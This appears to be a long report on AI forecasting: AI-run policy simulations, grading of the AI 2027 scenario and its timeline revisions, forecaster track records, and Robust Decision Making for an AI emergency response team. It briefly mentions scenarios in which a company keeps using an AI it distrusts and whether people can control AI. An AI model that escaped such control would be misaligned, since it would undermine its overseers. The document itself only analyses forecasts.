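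The Metaculus results are a good reason to believe that the best AI systems now roughly match skilled people on ordinary questions, which people can settle within months. A game master faces harder ones. It might have to decide whether a company would hide a dangerous model from its government in 2029, after two other invented events. It has no market price to copy and no news from 2029 to read. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which an AI forecaster's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without access to search. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better.)

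A game master's rulings are also conditional, because each depends on what has already happened in the story. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among the challenges that remain now that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. The small ForecastBench-Sim pilot already gave some reason for doubt.

### Testing simulations on the past

Nobody can check a simulation of 2030 until 2030, so Forethought suggests testing the method on history. Researchers would take a model trained only on text written up to, say, 2015, simulate the following five years many times, and compare the results with what actually happened.

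The model must actually not know the outcome, because telling a current model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know. WarAgent, mentioned in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), used language models to simulate both world wars. A model trained on thousands of books about those wars could reproduce their course from memory, perhaps even if the researchers changed the countries' names.

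Later knowledge can also leak in through a search tool, which may return recently updated pages even when someone asks for old ones. The developers of one well-regarded AI forecaster found leaks in 1.65 percent of its search results. At that rate, if a system reads 50 independent results for a question, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9835⁵⁰, or 56 percent. Finally, the people who design the test know what happened, so they may choose the actors and rules that turned out to matter, even if they don't intend to cheat.

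A model trained only on old text avoids the first problem, but if it is smaller or less capable than current models, its results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. Even a good match with one historical episode would prove little, because events could have gone many other ways. Researchers would need about 64 independent episodes to detect that a game master assigns a 30 percent probability to outcomes whose true probability is 20 percent. With that many episodes, the standard error is 5 points (√(0.2 × 0.8/64)), so the 10-point gap equals two standard errors. An analyst can easily produce 400 simulated runs, but recent history doesn't contain many independent technological transitions.

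Researchers could learn faster by checking the early parts of a scenario against what happened. A simulation that starts in January 2027 contains hundreds of small predictions about that spring, for example that a certain company will delay a product or that a bill will pass. Checking these would show whether the game master is generally too cautious or too dramatic, but not whether it can realistically simulate events without precedent, such as the first time a company automates all its research.

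### Can AI agents make use of a simulator?

An AI system that advises a government might run simulations before it recommends anything. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents benefit from access to a simulator. They gave nine models, including GPT-5 and versions of Llama and Qwen, the option of testing an action in the simulator before taking it.

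One set of tasks included crossing a frozen lake, pushing boxes in a puzzle and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the task, so its predictions were always right. Even so, the average success rate fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models and stayed the same for one. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by 1 or 2 points. One Llama model used the simulator in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. Many agents planned over and over without making progress. Requiring agents to simulate first made the results even worse.

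The other tasks were questions about pictures. For these, the agents could use a learned world model, the video generator Wan2.1, to produce images of what might happen. Most agents rarely did, GPT-5 never did, and accuracy barely changed.

This study provides little direct evidence about policy scenarios. Its tasks are far simpler than politics, its models date from 2025 or earlier, and it measures how agents use a simulator, not whether a simulated government behaves like a real one. It does show that a better simulator doesn't always improve decisions, since an exact copy of the task didn't help most agents.

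Qian and colleagues observed that agents often used the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made, and people probably do the same. An unclear request could also return a convincing picture of the wrong answer. The researchers suggest simulating several competing possibilities and comparing them. An official who only asks the tool to show how the response team succeeds will probably get a good story about its success. It would be more useful to ask for separate runs in which the team succeeds, fails or makes no difference.

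### Overconfidence and misuse

Officials may trust simulations too much because the output looks like data. If an emergency occurs in 120 of 400 runs, that count reflects one model's assumptions, not observed events. For ordinary forecasts, developers can correct overconfidence by comparing a bot's past probabilities with what happened and adjusting new ones to match. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Developers can't make the same correction to simulations of 2030 because there are no outcomes yet to compare them with.

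Epstein proposes that anyone who publishes AI-judged results should also describe how the judge worked, how often its rulings were inconsistent and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. This would let readers discount a finding that depends on only 15 rulings. It would also make it harder to run the same scenario with several AI judges and publish only the most convenient result. In Epstein's exercise, switching between two models that judged freely changed the share of successful actions by nearly 10 percentage points.

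Forethought warns that people could use these tools to plan ways to benefit themselves at everyone else's expense, and that those who can afford the most computing power may get the best foresight. With a good simulator, the AI companies that already rehearse for a political revolt could test hundreds of messages on simulated legislators before speaking to the real ones. Forethought therefore wants these tools to be widely available, though it admits that its belief that they are beneficial overall is a judgement call.

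Governments face a further conflict of interest, because the companies they want to simulate also make the best models. A ministry simulating whether an AI company would hide its progress might be using that company's model as the game master. Earlier research found that AI judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. That does not show they also favour their developers, but a ministry could reduce the risk by using models from several countries and companies and having people review the most important rulings.

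Simulations can also become self-fulfilling, a risk that *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) raises for forecasts. If two governments each run simulations in which the other breaks an agreement on AI, both may refuse to sign one, and the simulations will seem to have been right.

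## How accurate the models and scenarios have been

Nobody can yet compare a simulation of 2030 with the real 2030, but some written scenarios are old enough to check against events. Their causal stories need to be checked separately from their dated predictions, because a prediction can come true for reasons the scenario didn't include. It also matters whether a scenario led anyone to prepare, which was the purpose of the method at Shell.

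### The dated predictions of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* states that its goal was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to check its predictions against their dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They calculated a pace for each measurable quantity, where 1 means that it moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, such as the arrival in mid-2025 of AI agents that few people used.

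The table also includes later results from the AI Futures Project, which reviewed the scenario again in August, and a revenue comparison from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
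| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Gap between Chinese and leading American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
| Leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal insiders, mid-2026 | Yes | Probably not |

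The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, which gives 0.58 to 0.66. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but they consider this a worse measure. The scenario greatly overestimated progress on SWE-bench, predicting a 13-point rise in the best score when the actual rise was 2.5. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated it, expecting a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81, and their forecast of AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual amount.

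In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9. Some of that improvement comes from a change in grading, as the team removed its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench. Its largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey it had chosen to measure this shows no increase, but the team thinks AI is much more prominent than a year ago and wonders whether it chose the wrong survey.

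There have been few outside checks. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in the autumn of 2025, found that essentially every prediction for August had come true by the end of September, a delay it described as a matter of weeks. But the scenario was published in early April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six, a pace of 0.83. These were also the easiest predictions to verify. Another critic objected that the 0.65 figure mostly reflects benchmarks and data centres, while the speed-up of AI research, which drives the whole scenario, had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level.

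The team also uses the pace to adjust its dates. It takes the scenario to have coding automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 0.75 times the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027, and at 0.6 times, 35 months, until March 2028. This adjustment assumes that every part of the scenario slips by the same proportion. Delays in a feedback loop aren't proportional, because a small delay in automating research also delays everything that automated research would have produced.

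### Did the causal story hold?

In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI research, and a race with China pushes the leading company to keep using a system it has reason to distrust. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that this speed-up was behind the scenario's schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. As a result, their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the scenario's starting level.

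Nine months later they reversed this judgement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They estimate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Taking 80 percent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). But METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, for which the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4. METR also warns that much of the evidence it could not publish has several plausible interpretations.

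Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met it.

Even if that is right, it supports only part of *AI 2027*. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The last months of the scenario depend on that continued acceleration. The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate so far, because China has not merged its AI projects.

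### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described AI year by year and anticipated models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and US restrictions on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* remarks that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, worked on *AI 2027*, so this isn't an independent verdict. *What 2026 Looks Like* also gave a large role to AI propaganda, but a member of the *AI 2027* team has acknowledged that it was less effective than feared.

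People remember this scenario because it did well, which makes its success hard to interpret. If a hundred people had written scenarios in 2021, each with a 5 percent chance of looking this good by luck, the chance of at least one such success would be over 99 percent. *AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill because readers knew whose forecasts they were checking before the results came in. Its pace of 0.65 to 0.9 is good evidence that the first scenario's success was more than luck.

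### Did either scenario help anyone prepare?

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the first scenario, which helped the company more than it helped anyone prepare. The second scenario reached a vice president, and on 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to the US Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, according to the AI Futures Project. These events are evidence that the scenarios got attention, but evidence of preparation would be a plan, law or team that exists because someone took a scenario seriously. The published gradings don't cover whether one exists.

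A government that started building its eighteen-month response team when *AI 2027* came out would have had it ready in October 2026, just before METR's report. A government that waited for the report would have its team ready in May 2028. The scenario could therefore have been useful to the first government even at a pace of 0.65.

### titotal's critique of the first model

The dates in *AI 2027* drew on a forecasting model, and in June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of that model. The critique mainly targeted the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before.

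When a forecast assumes that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do takes less time than the last, the result can depend mostly on that assumption. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 10 percent less time, and automating coding requires 16 doublings, the wait is 45 × (1 − 0.9¹⁶), or about 37 months. If today's AI could handle only tasks a thousand times shorter, it would need ten more doublings, but the wait would rise only to 42 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the same change would add 45 months.

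titotal also pointed out that a graph the team had shared didn't match the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo now acknowledge an error in it, and the error affects their grades. Measured against the published graph, time horizons grew at a pace of 0.66. Measured against a central run of the April 2025 model, they grew at 1.04.

The team replied that the critique didn't overturn its main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. It also challenged others to build a better model. The team first said that the critique wouldn't move its overall median much, then added that the resulting changes might. In July 2025, Lifland's median forecast for when AI would match top experts at nearly everything moved from 2031 to 2033. The reasons were the corrections to the model and a METR trial, described by Sarma and colleagues, in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower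 with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

A reader commenting on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* agreed that it is wise to make some allowance for unknown unknowns, but argued that a probabilistic model is still better than none. That is true if readers can see which assumptions produce the answer, but in this case an outsider had to work through the model to find out.

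### From 2027 to 2032 and back

The AI Futures Project has since changed its published dates several times, and the dates refer to slightly different milestones. The first model's forecast was for a "superhuman coder", which is somewhat more capable than the later Automated Coder. The November 2026 forecasts are for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI.

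| Published | Forecast | Median date | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First model, superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 | |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model at comparable settings, superhuman coder | 2032 | Rebuilt model |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Faster progress, and a lower bar |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, Automated Coder | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | New methods and revised guesses |
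| November 2026 | All the authors, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | METR's report |

The jump to 2032 came mostly from rebuilding the model, which the team says moved its views more than anything it had observed since April. The largest change was to assume less help from AI before coding is fully automated. METR's report contradicts that assumption. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the new model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. If METR is right, the rebuilt model was less accurate on this point than the scenario it replaced, despite having better foundations.

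The April 2026 change was closer to a response to evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to a new version of METR's measurements, added three recent models and shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon, with Kokotajlo's estimate falling from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the estimated horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one.

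A simplified calculation with a constant doubling time can separate the effects of these two changes. Suppose that AI starts at a time horizon of 3 hours and that a year of work is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes 11 doublings, or 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces the wait to about 38 months. Roughly 16 of the 22 months saved come from a measured trend, and the other 6 come from a judgement about what an Automated Coder needs. The real model doesn't keep the doubling time constant, so its numbers differ.

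In August the team added two methods that don't need a time horizon (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

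This method depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, which would move the date up to September 2027. METR's more recent study of programmers found as little as 1.04, which would give the spring of 2030, though METR thinks that figure is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Self-reports are weak evidence, since the programmers in the earlier trial misjudged even the direction of the effect.

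All three methods gave nearly the same date, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But one person chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project admits that its members may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland and Kokotajlo also got dates 26 months apart from the same model. Lifland's 80 percent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The November update kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulated run that did not match METR's estimate of the speed-up. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. This is a clean way to add new evidence, but the remaining runs were very unlikely under the model. The median date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, and self-reported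 gains in research productivity give mid-2028. The team could not establish why its model had been wrong.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also argues that forecasters should have made much of this update months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. That criticism is fair, but it was also reasonable to discount companies' statements about themselves until outsiders had looked.

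### Which forecasters came closest?

Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the eighteen months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it would probably take six to eighteen.

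Much of the comparison uses questions from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on the first two questions below.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
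| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

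Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by its AI agents. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the expert panel put the chance by 2040 at 81 percent and another quarter put it at only 30 percent. Those two forecasts could be tested much sooner than most of the experts expected, and their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.49 (lower is better).

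Todd's conclusion needs some caution, partly because Todd had argued publicly in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, and the results favour that view. The five misses are also closer to one mistake than to five separate ones. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and a forecaster who guessed that it wouldn't would have been too low on almost every benchmark. Todd's revenue forecast, a combined $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so people who underestimated the technology did not necessarily misjudge its economic effects.

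The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated extinction risk for months without reaching agreement, shows a similar pattern over a longer period. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. On questions about the near future, the experts did better than the superforecasters, but neither group did well. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent.

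### RAND's reliability ratings

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues rate how far decision-makers can rely on the usual signals about AI timelines.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more capability |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecast dates moving earlier across methods | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
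| Continuing gains from scale | Medium | The trend may break if methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in inputs move them a lot |
| Economic forecasts | Low | Economists and AI researchers disagree |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. Nobody can measure that accuracy for human-level AI, because it hasn't been developed. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that expert predictions looked much like non-expert predictions and past predictions that had failed.

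Sarma and colleagues also find that most influential models were each built by a single team or person, and that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or vary the assumptions. They would like institutions independent of AI companies to do this checking routinely, as happens with climate and economic models. titotal did some of this checking in a critique of one model.

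The high rating for earlier dates seems generous. Surveys, markets and models can move together because the same people read the same reports, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters' shared social networks can produce shared errors. They also say that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has little practical importance. That may be true for long-term research funding, but if a government started setting up a response team in January 2026 and needed eighteen months to finish, the team would be too late for an emergency in early 2027 and ready well before one in 2030.

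### Forecasts that change the result

A forecast can also affect the event it describes. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip. The semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies that fell behind it expected to lose to those that kept up. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues see the same effect in optimistic AI forecasts, and add that pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make governments complacent.

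Warnings can have the opposite effect, making the event they predict less likely. Suppose that an AI emergency has a 60 percent chance if nobody warns of it, and that a published forecast of probability p leads governments to take precautions that reduce the chance to 0.6 − 0.5p. If a forecaster ignores this effect and announces 60 percent, the true chance falls to 30 percent. Someone checking many such forecasts would conclude that the forecaster exaggerates. Only a forecast of 40 percent would still be correct after governments react, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. But announcing 60 percent would do more to prevent the emergency, because it lowers the chance to 30 percent rather than 40.

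*AI 2027* is hard to grade because it is also a warning, and its team would be glad if governments slowed the race and proved it wrong. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts didn't make clear whether they assumed this, so some of the dates in the table above aren't strictly comparable. The new condition keeps a successful warning from counting as a bad forecast, but if governments or companies do slow AI down, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

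### Does short-term accuracy carry over to unprecedented events?

Sarma and colleagues doubt that being good at predicting next year's benchmark scores makes someone good at predicting when AI will match people at everything. Superforecasters know how to forecast and AI researchers know the subject, but there is no evidence on which kind of knowledge matters more here. Todd's experience suggests that people can overestimate or underestimate AI progress when they move from familiar questions to unfamiliar ones. Todd expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and making new discoveries, but AI crossed it within months.

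For the most extreme events, even the final outcome would be weak evidence about who forecast better. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and experts put it at 3 percent. If it doesn't happen, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome a probability only 1.03 times as high as the experts did (0.9962/0.97). The experts' better forecasts on mathematics and benchmarks don't show that their extinction forecast is better, because extinction also depends on whether people can control the AI and how they respond to early failures.

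Questions about intermediate steps are more useful. The August model assigned a probability of less than 4 percent to the speed-up that METR's report implied three months later. If METR's estimate is right and another model had assigned the speed-up 40 percent, this result would favour that model by more than ten to one. Unlike a correct guess about OpenAI's revenue, it also tests how AI affects the pace of AI research, which the later dates depend on.

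## Finding plans that hold up across many futures

Between 2025 and 2026, forecasters moved their dates for automated AI research by years in both directions. A government deciding whether to build a response team can't wait for forecasters to agree. Robust Decision Making is a procedure for choosing a plan despite this uncertainty. Analysts run each plan through a world model under thousands of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, and use those findings to improve it. They want a plan that does reasonably well in almost every future, even if some other plan would do better in any given one.

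### The procedure

The method grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about detailed combat simulations. When Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to provide insight. This raised the question of what a model is good for if nobody trusts its predictions. One answer is that it can show what follows from many assumptions without treating any of them as correct.

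Lempert and colleagues turned that answer into a full procedure in 2003. Analysts and decision-makers first list the uncertainties they can't control, the actions they could take, their measures of success, and the relationships among these.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle for testing and improving plans. A computer generates a large database of runs, each showing how one plan performs in one future. Statistical analysis then identifies groups of futures in which the plan does badly. Planners either use these groups to design a better plan or decide that the weakness is worth accepting. They repeat the cycle until they settle on a plan.

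Analysts often measure performance by regret, an idea they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. For plan j in future f,

Regret(j, f) = loss of plan j in f − smallest loss of any plan in f

Regret measures how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done, so it doesn't count losses that no plan could have avoided. If every plan would lose 100 in some future, all of them have zero regret there, and that future gives no reason to prefer one over another.

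### Three plans in three futures

Suppose the government can wait, build the full team now, or build in stages by hiring a small core and expanding it when a trigger is met. The invented losses below include the cost of the team and the damage from emergencies, with regret in brackets.

| Plan | Slow progress | Medium | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 100 (70) | 70 |
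| Build now | 30 (30) | 30 (10) | 30 (0) | 30 |
| Build in stages | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 50 (20) | 20 |

Building in stages has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the best plan under Savage's minimax regret rule. A government that cared only about the worst possible loss would build now, because its loss could never exceed 30. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, says this worst-case rule is often too conservative. Analysts can also count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below an acceptable limit. With a limit of 20, building in stages passes in all three futures and each of the other plans passes in two. The review concludes that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer.

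Another problem with minimax regret is that the choice between two plans can depend on a third that nobody wants. Suppose an official adds an emergency freeze on AI development, with losses of 60, 60 and 0. The freeze has a maximum regret of 60, so it isn't chosen. But it lowers the best achievable loss in the fast future from 30 to 0, which raises the maximum regret of building in stages to 50. Building now still has a maximum regret of 30, so it becomes the chosen plan, even though neither plan's losses have changed.

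Savage knew that his minimax regret rule had faults. Lempert and colleagues recount the warnings that it can give too much weight to unlikely disasters and that members of a group can manipulate the result by misstating their views. They use regret mainly to search for weaknesses in plans and leave the final choice to people.

### Finding the conditions for failure

A database of thousands of failed runs is no easier to use than a collection of scenarios, so scenario discovery reduces it to a short description of the futures in which a plan fails. The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

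In the small model of warning time, for example, T is the number of months between AI doing most AI research and the first emergency, and H is the number of months companies hide the change. The team takes 18 months to build, so waiting for a public sign before starting fails whenever T − H is less than 18. An analyst runs the model 10,000 times, with T spread evenly between 0 and 60 and H between 0 and 24, and the plan fails in about 5,000 runs.

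PRIM starts with a box that contains all the runs. It tests cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5 percent of the runs, from each edge, which here means the low and high ends of T and H. It makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats the process on the smaller box. The early cuts all remove high values of T, because waiting never fails when T is above 42. After about fourteen cuts, the box contains the runs in which T is below 30.

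Analysts judge a box by its density, the share of runs inside it that fail, and its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains. Both are 90 percent for the box with T below 30. Widening the box to T below 42 raises coverage to 100 percent but lowers density to 71 percent. Narrowing it to T below 18 raises density to 100 percent but lowers coverage to 60 percent, so the analyst has to choose between higher density and higher coverage.

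According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), smaller slices are generally better, but they sometimes lead PRIM to trim the range of a variable that doesn't matter. Decision trees, the main alternative, often achieve better coverage and density, yet studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy. One likely reason is that officials can remember a single box more easily than a tree with many branches.

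In this case the box gives officials a simple rule: waiting is unsafe if an emergency could come within thirty months. They could then revise the plan by adding a reporting law. If the law reduced H to zero, waiting would fail only when T is below 18, and the number of failures would drop from 5,000 to 3,000. A reporting law can't prevent the remaining 3,000, because even an immediate announcement would come too late. To avoid those failures, the government has to start building before AI does most AI research.

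### A complete example

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the whole cycle on the larger question of how rich and poor countries could keep growing through the twenty-first century without ruining the environment. One of their early plans required that pollution per dollar of output stop rising after 2010. It performed well across the first set of futures they examined. They then had a computer search from 500 random starting points for futures in which the plan failed. In the worst one, reducing pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had historically, and meeting the target destroyed their economies.

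The researchers therefore added a "safety valve" that relaxed the target whenever the cost exceeded 1 percent of GDP. They tested the new plan in 2,278 futures, and it had high regret in 51. They had no good way to estimate how likely those 51 were, so they calculated how likely the 51 would have to be to change the decision. A plan with looser but fixed targets would be better only if each of the 51 were nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 19 percent (51 × 10 / (51 × 10 + 2,227)).

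They also asked RAND experts from several fields to suggest surprises that might defeat the plan. When they included an unexpected technological advance, the plan led to high regret in 61 of 2,264 futures. Switching plans would be justified if each of those 61 were about five times as likely as each of the other futures. Their total probability would then be about 12 percent, a lower threshold than before, so the plan is somewhat less robust than it first appeared.

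The method matters more than the policy result, because the model divided the world into only two regions and left out education and many other factors. But officials can use the same kind of result for AI, because it is easier to discuss whether the dangerous futures have a total probability above 19 percent than to agree on a probability for each of thousands of futures.

### Signposts and triggers

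The safety valve is an adaptive plan, which specifies in advance how the government will respond to what it learns. Warren Walker and co-authors developed a general method for such plans, dynamic adaptive planning, in 2001. Planners choose a basic plan and identify the assumptions it needs to succeed. They can make an assumption more likely to hold, for example with a law that reduces secrecy, or limit the damage if it fails, for example by arranging to borrow engineers from other agencies. They also choose signposts to monitor and set a trigger for each prepared action.

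Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues extended this approach in 2013 with dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which map possible sequences of actions. The maps show when each action would stop being good enough and what planners could do next. An action that looks cheap today may be a poor choice if it rules out the best later options. For example, a government that lends all its AI engineers to other ministries may save money now but be unable to expand the response team quickly.

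Auckland Council explains triggers with the example of rising seas. When floods become more frequent than an agreed level, the council has to take different or additional action before conditions reach the threshold at which damage occurs. The trigger has to come before the threshold by at least the time it takes to act. If a sea wall fails after the sea rises 50 centimetres, a replacement takes twenty years to build and the sea rises 1 centimetre a year, construction has to start by the time it has risen 30 centimetres. If the sea rises twice as fast, construction has to start by 10 centimetres.

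The same calculation is harder for AI because the signpost may move much faster. Suppose officials want the response team to be ready when AI does 90 percent of AI research. In the worked example based on Kwa's model, this happens at the start of 2029, so they should begin preparing the team eighteen months earlier, when AI does about 70 percent. Eighteen months before reaching 90 percent, AI would be doing only 41 percent at the fast end of Kwa's range for automation and 78 percent at the slow end. To be early enough across the whole range, officials would have to begin at 41 percent. In the slow case, the team would then be ready about 2.7 years before anyone needed it.

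The 50 percent trigger that Sarma and colleagues suggest would leave only fifteen months in the fast case, and any delay in publishing the figure would shorten that further. They also propose a trigger based on AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks. Independent testers could check this without a company's internal data, though it is less directly related to how much research AI does. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals and monitoring them continuously, since annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

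*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* emphasises that a good signpost must give timely and reliable signals. These two qualities often conflict, because a lower trigger gives more notice but causes more false alarms. After two expensive false alarms, a finance ministry may refuse to fund a response to a third alarm.

The choice between the three plans for the response team depends on this reliability. If the trigger fires late, the loss from building in stages in the fast future might be 90 instead of 50. That plan's maximum regret would then be 60, and building now, with a maximum regret of 30, would become the best choice. Suppose the trigger fires on time with probability q. The average loss from building in stages in the fast future is 90 − 40q, so its average regret there is 60 − 40q, which is below 30 only if q is greater than 75 percent. A government that doubts the trigger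 would fire on time at least three times out of four should build the full team now.

### From flood defences to AI

The Dutch Delta Programme has used adaptive pathways to plan flood protection for a changing climate and society, and planners in New Zealand have also applied them to flood risk. Analysts studying the Colorado River Basin used Robust Decision Making to organise investments in water supply. They calculated the best set of measures for each of many futures, then put the measures that appeared in most sets first and made the others depend on how conditions developed. David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared climate policies across 1,611 futures and found that a carbon tax combined with technology subsidies was more robust than either policy alone.

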